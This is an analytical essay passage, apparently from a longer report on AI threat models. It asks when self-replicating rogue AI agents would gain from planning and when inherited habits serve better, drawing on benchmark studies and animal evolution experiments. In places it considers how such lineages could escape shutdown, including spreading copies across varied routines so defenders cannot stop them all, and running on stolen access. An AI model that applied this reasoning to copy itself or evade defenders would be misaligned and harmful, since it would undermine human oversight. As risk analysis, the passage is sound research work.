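### Fewer losses instead of more copies

Selection can also favour planning if it helps copies survive. If planning doesn't raise the success rate, a planner makes x × b fewer new copies per period, so selection favours it only if planning lowers its loss rate by more than x × b.

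Suppose agents make 0.5 new copies per existing copy in each period, and that spending 20% of their compute on planning halves their losses:

| | Losses of 0.30 without planning | Losses of 0.05 without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replicator | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Planner | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.40 − 0.025 = 0.375 |

The planner gives up 0.1 copies in both cases. It saves 0.15 when losses are heavy but only 0.025 when they are light. With these numbers, planning yields a net gain only if simple replicators lose more than a fifth of their copies in each period.

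The faster an agent copies itself, the more copies it gives up by planning. If each agent made five new copies per period, the same 20% reduction would mean one fewer new copy per existing copy. Even a planner that never lost a copy could not outgrow simple replicators, because avoiding losses saves at most one copy per existing copy.

### What a delay does

Some planning has to come before the agent starts. Suppose a planner thinks for D days without growing and then grows at a rate of r′ a day, while a simple replicator grows at r from the beginning. If they start with equal numbers, they are level again on the day t when r′ × (t − D) = r × t, which gives

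t = r′D / (r′ − r)

If the planner spends five days planning and then grows at 0.12 a day against its rival's 0.10, it catches up after 30 days, when each has about 20 times as many copies as at the start. At 0.20 a day it would need only ten days, and at 0.11 it would need 55. If it grew at 0.12 but lost 5% of its copies a day while planning, it would need about 43 days.

The formula also shows how long a plan has to stay useful. Suppose prices or defences change so often that the planner has to stop and think for five days in every 20. It then grows for 15 days at 0.12, a total of 1.8, while its rival grows for 20 days at 0.10, or 2.0, so the planner falls further behind every 20 days. If it has to stop for only five days in every 40, it grows more than its rival, by 4.2 to 4.0. Robalino and Robson reach a similar result, in which sophisticated players lose their advantage if new situations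 arrive too quickly.

Except in a race for the same machine, a pause of a few seconds hardly matters by this measure. A pause of 24 seconds, about the gap between o1 and GPT-4o, would leave a population growing at 0.12 a day about 0.003% smaller.

For people who use AI agents, waiting can be more expensive than the computation. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) valued a user's time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. On tasks that models solved at every setting, waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the combined cost of running an agent. A rogue agent has no user waiting for it and loses only the growth it would have had in the meantime, so it can think for minutes without losing much, but perhaps not for days.

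### Why the best depth is finite

An agent that looks several steps ahead has to consider each action it could take, then each action it could take after that, and so on. With three options at every step, there are three possible sequences of one action, nine of two and 59,049 of ten. With k options, each further step multiplies the number of sequences by k.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, assume that each further step of planning prevents the same fraction of the remaining failures, so the first few steps help most. They call this a minimal model and have not measured the fraction. Combining the model with the break-even condition gives a best planning depth.

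Suppose an agent with three options at each step succeeds in 40% of its attempts without planning, and each step of foresight prevents a fifth of the remaining failures. Working out one possible result takes 0.1% of its compute. The last column shows how many working copies it gets from a budget that would pay for 100 attempts without planning:

| Steps ahead | Results to work out | Share of compute | Success rate | Working copies |
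|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 40% | 40 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 52% | 52 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.2% | 62% | 61 |
| 3 | 39 | 3.9% | 69% | 67 |
| 4 | 120 | 12% | 75% | 66 |
| 5 | 363 | 36% | 80% | 51 |

Planning three steps ahead is best, and a sixth step would take more compute than the agent has. Ten times as much compute would raise the best depth to only five steps.

In this example a little foresight is very useful and takes little compute, so it might also determine whether the population survives. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a population of independent agents grows only if their chance of success is greater than the loss rate divided by the number of copies that a success brings. If each agent could make one attempt per period and half of all copies disappeared, a population that did not plan would shrink by 10% per period, while one that looked three steps ahead would grow by 17%.

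An agent can look further ahead if it ignores most of its options. If it considers two options at each step, 126 evaluations let it search six steps ahead, but if it considers three, 120 evaluations reach only four. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, calculated how best to spread a limited number of evaluations over a large tree of decisions. In most conditions it was best to search deeply and consider only about two options at each step. Searching broadly was better only when good outcomes were rare and the agent could make few evaluations, and then usually by a small margin.

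In their model, however, the agent learns as much from evaluating a distant step as from a near one. A real agent's errors compound, so an agent that predicts each step correctly 90% of the time gets six steps in a row right only 53% of the time. It may do better to plan a few steps, act, and plan again with what it has learned. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone packing for a flight who plans to take a car to the airport but leaves the route from security to the gate for later.

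### How much success extra thinking buys

Researchers have measured how success rises with test-time compute, mostly by varying how long a model reasons, which is only a rough guide to how much it plans. They measure the length of reasoning in *tokens*, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which are often short words or parts of words.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced models to stop or continue reasoning at set lengths on 60 competition problems in mathematics. The first two columns below show the results for a version of DeepSeek's R1. The others show how many correct answers a budget of a million tokens would buy if each attempt used compute only for reasoning, or also used the equivalent of 10,000 or 100,000 tokens for other things:

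| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Reasoning only | Plus 10,000 | Plus 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 564 | 26.9 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 189 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 116 | 33.2 | 4.5 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 67 | 29.9 | 5.0 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47 | 25.4 | 5.0 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 34 | 21.1 | 4.7 |

If an attempt uses compute only for reasoning, the shortest reasoning is by far the most efficient, because 500 tokens give half the accuracy of 12,000. If each attempt also uses a lot of compute for other things, much longer reasoning is worthwhile because it makes wasting that compute less likely. Rogue agents could be in either position. An agent that was shut down after a failed attempt would lose far more than the tokens it used.

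Accuracy fell beyond 12,000 tokens because the model increasingly changed correct answers to wrong ones. From about 7,000 tokens on, it did this more often than it corrected wrong answers. In another set of problems graded by difficulty, the best results came with about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and about 7,500 for the hardest.

On some tasks, almost any reasoning makes models less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant statistics in the middle of the question. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it hardly reasoned, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. A simple replicator would do better than a planner on a task like this even if planning used no compute.

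These models are old, but Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight models from 2026. They used each model's *effort* setting, which controls how much it reasons and often how it works. The 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which an agent carries out by typing commands, are closer to what a rogue agent would do than mathematics is. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved 66% of them without reasoning, 76% at low effort, 85% at high effort and 82% at extra high. With one run per task, the drop from high to extra high could be chance. Going from low to extra high multiplied the model's success rate by 1.07, but made it 2.5 times as expensive on tasks that it solved at every setting. The weaker GPT-5.6-luna gained more, rising from 49% at low effort to 71% at extra high.

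Turning reasoning off completely sometimes raised the cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) reports something similar for Claude Sonnet 5. When conditions changed during the test, the model used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort but 9,741 at medium, because it searched less blindly. In cases like these, moderate reasoning saves more compute than it uses, so it meets the break-even condition. But the agents faced varied tasks, and a simple replicator that already had a suitable routine would not need to search.

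Small amounts of extra effort can also achieve little. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 2.0% of a set of long computer tasks with about 50 steps per task and 2.5% with about 100, but 6.5% with about 200. Most of the tasks probably need more than 100 steps. Going from 100 to 200 steps more than doubled the success rate, which is rare when effort doubles. After that, returns diminished again, and about 1,300 steps gave 11.5%. These steps were actions rather than planning, but if planning has a similar threshold, a line of simple replicators that began to plan a little would face a fitness valley, doing worse before it did better.

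Very long runs eventually do worse than starting again. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly. They compared the agents' progress with that expected from independent attempts, where the best of ten beats a single other attempt ten times out of eleven. Several agents improved faster than independent attempts would at first, but all improved more slowly by the end. In one packing problem, an agent built on the model Kimi K2.7 fell behind that rate of improvement at 38 million tokens. Their ratings imply that splitting 100 million tokens across three runs would beat one long run about 82% of the time and ten short runs about 89% of the time.

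One explanation the researchers suggest is that an agent commits early to an approach and then has trouble leaving it. Human experts kept improving for days on similar problems, while the agents levelled off within their runs. An agent that thought for five days before copying itself would therefore probably waste much of that time. A population of simple replicators makes fresh starts anyway, but these help only if they differ from one another.

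Trying something can also work better than thinking about it. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 solved 73% of 15 hard programming tasks by reasoning alone with a budget of 5,000 tokens, and 93% when it could run its code, see what went wrong and try again. In Dennett's terms, it did better as a Skinnerian creature than as a Popperian one. But failing a programming test does no harm, while a rogue agent's failed attempt might alert the people looking for it.

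### Large models and small ones

A planner may need a larger model as well as more reasoning. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, running GPT-5.6-luna on all four sets of tasks cost $49.80, while running GPT-5.6-sol cost $1,506, about 30 times as much. Sol cost nine times as much as luna on Terminal-Bench and 74 times as much on the software-engineering tasks. These costs reflect OpenAI's prices, which may not be proportional to the compute the models use.

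On Terminal-Bench, averaged over all effort settings, an attempt cost about 4 cents with luna and 37 cents with sol. Luna succeeded 55% of the time and sol 77%. If the model were the only expense, luna would achieve six times as many successes per dollar. But sol would achieve more per dollar if each attempt had other expenses of more than about 77 cents, such as an hour on a data-centre processor at one to two dollars.

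Small models should therefore win where attempts use few other resources, and large ones where each attempt ties up other valuable resources. More reasoning can partly make up for a model's small size. On Terminal-Bench, the smaller model, luna, scored 71% at extra high effort, while sol scored 66% without reasoning.

### Turning deliberation up and down

A brain uses energy even when its owner is not planning, whereas an AI agent uses compute for planning only while it plans and can decide how much planning to do each time.

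People also quickly learn to plan more or less depending on what planning costs and how much it helps, as He, Jain and Lieder (2022) found in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*. When Ho and colleagues had 50 people solve mazes, participants tended to pause longer before the first move in mazes where a model that weighed the benefits of planning against its costs predicted more planning. The relationship was weak, explaining 12% of the variation between mazes. A person who stops planning still has to feed the brain, whereas an agent can use the compute it saves to copy itself.

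Current agents do a lot of unnecessary reasoning. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a second model marked text that an agent did not need, such as repeated plans. Removing this text while the agent worked cut its reasoning by 41% to 46%, and it still solved nearly as many tasks. If a planner could cut its planning from 40% of its compute to 23% in this way, it would need to get only 30% more out of the rest to break even, instead of 67%. But the second model also uses compute, so a rogue agent would save as much only if it learned to leave out the unneeded text by itself.

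Better timing can even improve results. *When2Think* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model when and how much to reason. On one set of competition problems, the method cut token use by 27.9% and raised accuracy from 46% to 56%. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule for when to give up on long runs. On records of past runs, the rule would have saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by only 2% to 3%.

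In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) state the general condition: an agent should make a new plan only if the expected gain outweighs the compute, the delay and the harm from changing plans too often. In Crafter, a survival game, their agents did best when they planned every few steps, and worse when they planned before every action or never planned. In another test, agents that planned before every action backtracked most often.

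Models do not automatically know when to plan. Paglieri and colleagues told a model with 70 billion parameters to plan only when necessary, but it tended to plan either always or never. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to choose when to plan, and it slightly outscored the larger model while using 85% fewer tokens. Sun and colleagues let newer models pick their own effort setting after reading the task, but the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

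Under a much simpler rule, the agent starts at the lowest effort and tries again at the highest only if a check shows that it has failed. In tests by Sun and colleagues, agents using this rule solved at least as many tasks as agents always using the highest effort, for every model and every set of tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the rule raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83% to 89% and lowered the bill by 17%, although the bill rose for four of the eight models.

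A rogue agent could use this rule for some of its work. It can easily check whether a new copy answers requests, so it could follow a routine first and plan only after a failure. But it can't check in advance whether the copy will still be running in a month.

Selection could act on these rules more easily than on the ability to plan. An agent's effort setting is often a single word in its configuration, which a copy would inherit. Changing "high" to "low" is a much smaller step than removing the ability to plan from a model's weights. If agents differed in such settings, the lineages that spread might be those that followed a routine nearly all the time and planned only when the gain was worth the compute. An agent that spent an average of 3% of its compute on planning would need to get only about 3% more out of the rest to make up for it.

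Planning only after a failure cannot work when the failure ends a lineage, because no agent is left to try again. In such cases, selection would favour agents that deliberate before the first attempt, provided they recognise the danger in time.

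## Whether an inherited habit can replace the planner

An agent that plans before its first attempt can spare its copies from planning. Suppose it compares 50 hosting companies, finds the one that gives it the most running time per dollar, and writes that company's name into the instructions its copies inherit. The copies then rent from that company without comparing anything. This saves compute, so they grow faster than a lineage in which every copy repeats the comparison. Dennett's Gregorian creatures benefit from other people's recipes in much the same way.

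But what the copies inherit is a habit, and it is only useful for as long as that company remains a good choice.

### Being right and being smart

Game theorists usually assume that players are extremely intelligent. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991), the economist Dale Stahl examined whether evolution would produce such players. He modelled a large population whose members meet in pairs and play the same game repeatedly. "Dumb" players always take one fixed action, and the initial population includes some for every possible action.

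The smart players differ in how far they reason. A smart-1 player knows the rules and how many dumb players take each action, and takes only actions that could be the best reply given that knowledge. A smart-2 player also knows how smart-1 players behave and allows for it. A smart-3 player allows for smart-2 players as well, and so on without limit. If several actions still look reasonable, the player chooses among them by an inherited order of preference.

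After each round, every type's share of the population changes according to the rule

change in share / current share = v × (own payoff − average payoff)

where v sets the speed. If v is 0.05 and a type earns 6 when the average is 4, its share rises by 10%.

In some games, repeated reasoning rules out every action but one. Stahl proved that in these games dumb players born to any other action die out, but those born to the right one survive alongside the smart players. He concludes that "being right is just as good as being smart". Dumb players born to the right action also survive in other games if the population's mix of actions settles down. Even if it never settles, dumb players cannot die out for good as long as there is some maximum level of smartness.

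In these results, being smart uses no resources. Stahl then supposes that each further level of smartness needs more upkeep, and that the upkeep eventually exceeds anything a player could earn from the game. Players above some level then die out, so smartness has a finite limit. Under his growth rule, once everyone takes the right action, even a little upkeep makes the smart players' share fall.

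That fall can be slow. Suppose a population starts with 97 planners and three simple replicators. Each simple replicator always rents from the same company, and no two share a company. The one that rents from the best company grows by 30% a week, and the other two grow by 20% and 10%. The planners also choose the best company but spend a fifth of their compute on planning, so they grow by 24%. At first, they do better than the average simple replicator. The lineage that started with the right habit needs 97 weeks to become as numerous as the planners, and only does so if its company is still the best choice by then.

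Stahl recognised that a game that never changes favours dumb players. He also thought it unfair to limit them to one action if the game did change, since even simple animals can tell different objects apart. A dumb player could inherit a list with one action for each game. There are M^N possible lists for M actions and N games, or nearly 3.5 billion for three actions and 20 games. A player born with the right list would again do as well as a smart one. If the number of games were infinite, players might still manage by sorting them into a few kinds. For games with two actions, three kinds might be enough: those where the first action is always better, those where the second is always better, and the rest.

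This part of Stahl's paper is conjecture. Robalino and Robson later proved that players who learn others' preferences can win if new situations keep arriving at a suitable pace. Stahl also assumes that the right habit exists from the start. Blind selection would be unlikely to find the right list among 3.5 billion, though it could improve a list one entry at a time. An agent that can plan could write much of the list directly.

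### Sensing a change or switching at random

Bacteria also have to cope with changing conditions. A cell can sense a change and respond to it, but it has to maintain the sensing machinery all the time. Alternatively, cells can switch between states at random, so that a few are always ready for the next change. Some *E. coli* cells, for example, spontaneously enter a slow-growing state in which antibiotics are less likely to kill them. Early experiments found no sign that these cells sense the antibiotic before switching.

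A mathematical model compares the two strategies. Let τ (tau) be the average number of hours between changes. Cells in the right state grow at a rate f, and cells in the wrong state grow more slowly by Δ (delta). The sensing machinery lowers growth by c at all times, and cells that sense a change switch at a rate H. The total growth over an average spell between changes is then

sensing: fτ − cτ − ln(1 + Δ/H)

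random switching: fτ − 1 − ln(Δτ/2) − I

In both formulas, the ln term is the growth lost while the population adjusts to a change. The 1 is the growth lost because some cells are always in the wrong state. I measures how hard it is to predict the next condition, and is zero if two conditions alternate. The second formula assumes that cells switch at the best rate, which matches the rate at which conditions change. If two alternating conditions each last 100 hours on average, each cell should switch about once every 100 hours.

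The upkeep of sensing, cτ, grows in proportion to the time between changes, whereas the loss from random switching grows only with its logarithm. Sensing therefore loses if changes are rare enough. Suppose that cells in the right state double about every 42 minutes (f = 1), cells in the wrong state do not grow at all (Δ = 1), sensing cells take about an hour to switch (H = 1), and sensing uses up 5% of growth (c = 0.05):

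| Hours between changes | Growth per hour with sensing | Growth per hour with random switching | Highest upkeep at which sensing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.915 | 0.835 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.943 | 0.951 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.949 | 0.993 | 0.65% |

The two strategies do equally well when conditions change about every 80 hours. Unpredictable changes favour sensing. If there were five conditions instead of two, and the other four were equally likely to come next, sensing would do better at 100 hours too, because the highest acceptable upkeep would rise to 5.6%.

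A cell that detects a chemical and switches state is following a habit that needs an input. It isn't planning, because it doesn't compare the likely results of several actions. But the comparison of upkeep also applies to a planner that maintains its ability to plan all the time and needs it only when something changes. A population of replicators can also prepare for a change that none of its members predicts. For example, if each copy of a simple replicator picked its hosting company at random from a list of three, the failure of one company would leave about two-thirds of the copies running.

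The model may exaggerate the disadvantage of planning, since an agent can switch its planning off. It also leaves out the situation in which planning would help most, when an agent needs a response that does not exist yet, because the cells already have a suitable state for every condition.

### One general rule or many special ones

A list of habits has to grow as the number of situations grows, while a planner can use one method in all of them. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, put this trade-off into a model. They wanted to explain altruism and spite, but their model also pits players with fixed actions against players who work out the best reply to each opponent. The upkeep of the two types is

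fixed actions: e × number of different actions

general rule: e + r

where e is the upkeep of one stored setting and r is the extra upkeep of working out replies.

In a single game, the fixed player needs only one setting, so the general rule is at a disadvantage whenever r is above zero. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that a fixed action is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. If players need K different actions for different games, the general rule has less upkeep when (K − 1) × e is greater than r.

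A list of fixed actions can suit each game exactly, so less upkeep was not enough for the general rule to win. In simulations with two games, DiGiovanni and colleagues had to make e 100 to 200 times as large as r before the general rule took over reliably. With smaller values, the population often alternated between the general rule and fixed actions. Even at these ratios, a single fixed action won if the two games were nearly identical or if one of them made up only 0.005% of play. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio might look unrealistically large, but reply that the ability to reason may be mostly a one-off investment, whereas an animal has to learn each habit and recognise when to use it.

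For software, the ratio is probably reversed. An agent needs almost no resources to store another line of instructions, but it uses compute every time it plans. If an agent had 100 units of compute a day, and each line took 0.1 units and planning took 10, the list of instructions would use less than planning until it had about 100 lines.

Agents also often get worse at choosing among stored procedures once a collection reaches tens to hundreds, according to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of the procedures that agents store and reuse. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents benefited much less from stored procedures when they had to search a collection of 34,000. When the collection held no procedures that people had written for the task, the agents did little better than agents without any.

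### What AI agents can already hand down

Developers already have several ways to let one system use another model's reasoning with less compute. One is *distillation*, in which they train a small model on a larger model's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had its 671-billion-parameter model R1 solve a large set of problems, then trained models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the correct solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better at mathematics than one of the same size that had learned by trial and error. Apparently a model of that size could use good ways of reasoning but had trouble discovering them.

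These small models still write out their reasoning, so they are more like small planners than habits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further step, in which developers train a model to imitate a long-reasoning model's good solutions, but with short answers. Newer models also do better than older ones when neither writes out any reasoning. In *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B got 65.0% of single decisions right, and the newer, smaller Qwen3.8-27B got 70.2%.

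Models that make good single decisions can still fail at long tasks. Chen and colleagues tested three models that each chose correctly in 67.8% of single steps but completed 5.7%, 17.4% and 26.5% of long tasks, possibly because a mistake in a long task changes every situation that follows. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) also found that accuracy on single decisions did not predict progress in games that models played from screenshots. Yet Gemma-4-31B, the best model on the long tasks in *System1-Arena*, completed 32.9% of them, also without writing any reasoning. It may still compare actions internally, so a lack of written reasoning does not prove that a model is acting from habit.

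A program that runs without any model is a clearer case. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised programs for 27 control tasks, such as playing Pong, balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204 and the finished ones 0.728. The best of four standard reinforcement learning methods reached 0.656. Claude took 23 hours to produce the programs, but an ordinary processor ran all the tests in 96 seconds.

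Across ten models, the first successful revision brought an average of 69% of a run's total improvement. Running another model, GLM-5.3, five times on every task and keeping the best programs increased building time more than tenfold but raised the score only from 0.718 to 0.746. A lineage that thought briefly and then copied the result might therefore get most of the benefit of planning, at least where the rules stay fixed, as in Pong.

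A stored plan can also leave some details open. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) had a large model write plans and a small one adapt them to similar tasks later. This halved the average bill and kept 97% of the accuracy of a system that always used the large model. On a set of financial questions, the system reused a plan for 46% and answered 85.5% correctly. When the researchers let it reuse plans for less similar questions, reuse rose to 64% and the bill halved again, but accuracy fell to 77%.

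Agents can share habits as *skill files*, which are written instructions for a type of task. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of such files, a small model with good instructions can match a larger one without them. In *SkillsBench* (2026), files written by people raised agents' success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points, but files that agents wrote for themselves lowered those rates by 8 to 12 points. More recent agents can write better files if they test and revise them. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 45.5% without files, 56.4% with human-written files and 60.7% with files improved automatically over repeated rounds.

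A rogue lineage could therefore inherit, or even download, good habits that no member worked out for itself. If it had to produce its own, it would need a way to test them, and it would learn poorly from tests that end in a shutdown.

### How fast the surroundings change

Stored instructions go out of date even when nobody is trying to defeat them. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) studied 105 software releases from 57 projects and found that every one made part of the existing skill files wrong, with a median of 92 outdated lines. The researchers chose which releases to study, so minor updates may do less damage. But nothing in the files showed that they were out of date, and an agent would have gone on following them. Even with a full record of what had changed, six leading agents repaired the files only partly. They averaged between 30 and 70 on a 100-point score that penalised both missed errors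 and needless edits.

Much of the difficulty in repairing a stored procedure is identifying what has gone wrong. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of change that can break one, including new web addresses, software versions and login methods. A model that was told which assumption had failed repaired the procedure in one round 78% of the time, compared with 10% when it was told only that the procedure was out of date.

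Suppose a planner always spends 20% of its compute on planning, adapts to every change at once, and grows at a rate of 0.08 a day. A second lineage follows a stored routine and grows at 0.10, but after each change it stops growing for D days while it notices the problem and works out a new routine. If changes come every T days, its average growth is

0.10 × (T − D) / T

which is more than 0.08 if T is greater than 5D. If the lineage needs two days to recover, the stored routine is better as long as changes are more than ten days apart. If it takes three more days to notice that the routine has failed, they have to be more than 25 days apart.

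A third lineage has the same routine but cannot plan. It matches the second lineage until the first change, then stops growing. If that change came on day 100, the constant planners would overtake it on day 125, assuming it lost no copies before then. So an inherited habit can replace most of the planning, but a lineage that also loses the ability to plan depends on luck, or on new instructions from somebody else, when conditions change. Long calm periods make this loss more likely, much as the Q-beta RNA lost the genes it no longer needed.

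How often a rogue agent would face such changes depends on how it gets its machines. An agent that rents them openly and pays its bills might use the same routine for months, until prices, terms or software change. One that runs on stolen access may have much less time, like the network that lost its access after about a day. Planning would help that agent only if it could plan faster than its conditions changed, or if the plan led it somewhere more stable.

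Unlike ordinary changes in the environment, defenders respond to what the agents do. If thousands of copies follow the same routine, people have many chances to discover it, and a defence that stops one copy may stop all of them. A successful habit that spreads can therefore stop working sooner than a rare one, which may attract no response. Copies that choose at random among several routines would be harder to stop all at once, even if none of them could plan. Planners that all inherit one plan have the same weakness, but any survivors can look for another.

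## What animals show about the price of thinking ahead

Biologists have bred animals to learn better or to have larger brains, and then measured what else changed. These experiments quantify the trade-off that Dennett left out, but for brain size and learning rather than for planning. A large brain has many uses besides planning, and an animal can learn a lot, as Skinnerian creatures do, without comparing possible actions. Most of the evidence on when planning itself is worthwhile comes from simulations.

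### Flies bred to learn

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, let flies lay eggs on two fruit jellies, one of them bitter. They later offered both jellies without the bitter taste and bred only from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter fruit between generations, so an inherited preference for one fruit was useless and only flies that remembered their own experience did well. Over 51 generations, the flies became better at learning.

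In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) found that larvae from fruit fly populations selected for learning ability were worse at competing for scarce food than larvae from unselected populations, whether or not they used that ability. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) compared flies that repeatedly had to learn with flies of the same stock that did not, and found that using the ability brought a further disadvantage. An AI agent that needs a larger model to plan well faces both kinds of burden, one from having the ability and one from using it.

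The trade-off also appears when selection acts on something other than learning. Flies that had evolved long lives were almost 40% worse at learning when young, according to Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) in *Learning ability and longevity*. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that adapted to poor food also became worse learners. In an experiment that Zimmer (2014) described in The New York Times, Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, so the males no longer had to find females or fight off rivals. After a few dozen generations, the males were worse at learning, much as the Q-beta RNA lost genes it had stopped needing.

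But the drawbacks of learning vary a lot. The parasitic wasps in *What are the costs of learning?* became fast learners within ten generations of selection, and their brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps. The researchers checked their lifespan, fat reserves, body size and eggs, and found only modest trade-offs. *The quick are the dead* summarises another experiment, in which male worms bred to be better at learning smells survived less well but fathered more offspring, so their overall fitness may have risen.

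A drop in some other trait does not prove that learning used up the resources, either. *Nematode mind*, a recent review, points out that traits can be negatively correlated for reasons other than competition for shared resources, such as one gene affecting both learning and growth. The fly experiments therefore show that better learning can come with lower fitness, but not how much of the loss came from running a better brain.

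### Guppies bred for larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, selected for brain size directly. They could not weigh the brain of a living fish, so they let guppies breed before dissecting them. In each of three groups of 75 pairs, they bred one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest. After two generations, brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines.

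The large-brained females did better on a test of learning which number of symbols signalled food. But large-brained fish had smaller guts than small-brained fish, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and had 19% fewer young in their first brood. A later paper from the same group gives the reduction in young as about 15%.

Biologists dispute whether the larger brains caused the better learning. Healy and Rowe challenged that interpretation, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Large-brained males later learned a maze faster, which supports the defence. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* found that brain size did not predict which females adopted an efficient strategy when the rewarded colour switched ten times. This test comes closer to measuring what planning requires,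 because an animal has to work out that the rule keeps changing.

To find out whether the larger brain was worth having, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. For six weeks there was no predator, almost no fish died, and brain size made no difference. Then the researchers added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week. After 13 weeks the survival rates were:

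| | Small-brained | Large-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males | 40.0% | 38.3% |

The difference in males could easily be due to chance. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained males gained nothing because they are also more colourful and so easier for predators to see, but the experiment did not test this.

A rough calculation suggests that the large-brained females' better survival about made up for their smaller broods, even with a predator in the stream. About 5.2% of them died each week, compared with 6.2% of the small-brained females. If those rates held for life, a large-brained female would live about 20% longer. If she also bred at a steady rate but had 19% fewer young each time, she would leave 1.20 × 0.81 = 0.97 times as many young as a small-brained female. With 15% fewer, she would leave 1.02 times as many.

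Without predators, a large brain was a clear disadvantage. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) found in *Large brains, short life* that large-brained guppies lived 22% shorter lives under benign conditions. Combined with 19% fewer young at a time, that would mean about 37% fewer young over a lifetime. The researchers therefore expect small brains and many young to succeed where predators are few and food is plentiful, and large brains and fewer young where predators are common and food is harder to find. This matches the break-even condition for rogue agents, under which planning can offset its compute use through better survival only when losses are heavy.

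The fish in the streams had almost as much food as they could eat, so the experiment left out any advantage a larger brain might give in finding food. It also covered only one species. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the theory that animals evolve large brains by evolving smaller guts, said she was reluctant to extend the 2013 result beyond guppies.

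Guppies can also adjust their brain size to some extent as they grow. The British Ecological Society's *Male guppies grow larger brains in response to predator exposure* reports that males that grew up with signs of predators nearby developed brains 21% heavier than those of other males. Females showed no such change, although they were the sex that benefited from larger brains in the streams.

### When planning beats a practised route

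In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) studied when planning helps an animal escape. They simulated a prey animal that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator one and a half times as fast chased it three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise.

Before every step, a planning prey simulated its own possible moves and the predator's responses. At the highest setting it simulated 5,000 states, enough to look about six moves ahead with four possible directions per move. The shortest way to safety took 14 moves. A habitual prey chose a complete route that had worked before and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did.

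On an open grid, which stood for open water, the habitual prey survived about as often as the best planner, however far the prey could see. The successful routes were nearly all alike and kept to the edges, so the prey had little to decide. On grids with many obstacles, habitual prey again did as well as planners, because there were few ways through. Planners clearly survived more often only at medium levels of clutter, where they hid behind obstacles and lured the predator one way before going another.

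Planners also needed to see far. When the researchers limited the planners' sight on these moderately cluttered grids, they did no better than habitual prey with long sight, and they stopped hiding. Mugan and MacIver think this may explain why planning seems more common on land than in water. Vertebrates could see about 100 times as far once they left the water, which gave animals that once had about a second to react enough time to plan. Savannas, with their patches of open ground and cover, resemble the grids on which planning helped most.

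For a rogue agent, sight roughly corresponds to how early it learns of a threat, and clutter to how many different responses it has. If it gets no warning, or has only one sensible response, it might as well follow a routine instead of planning.

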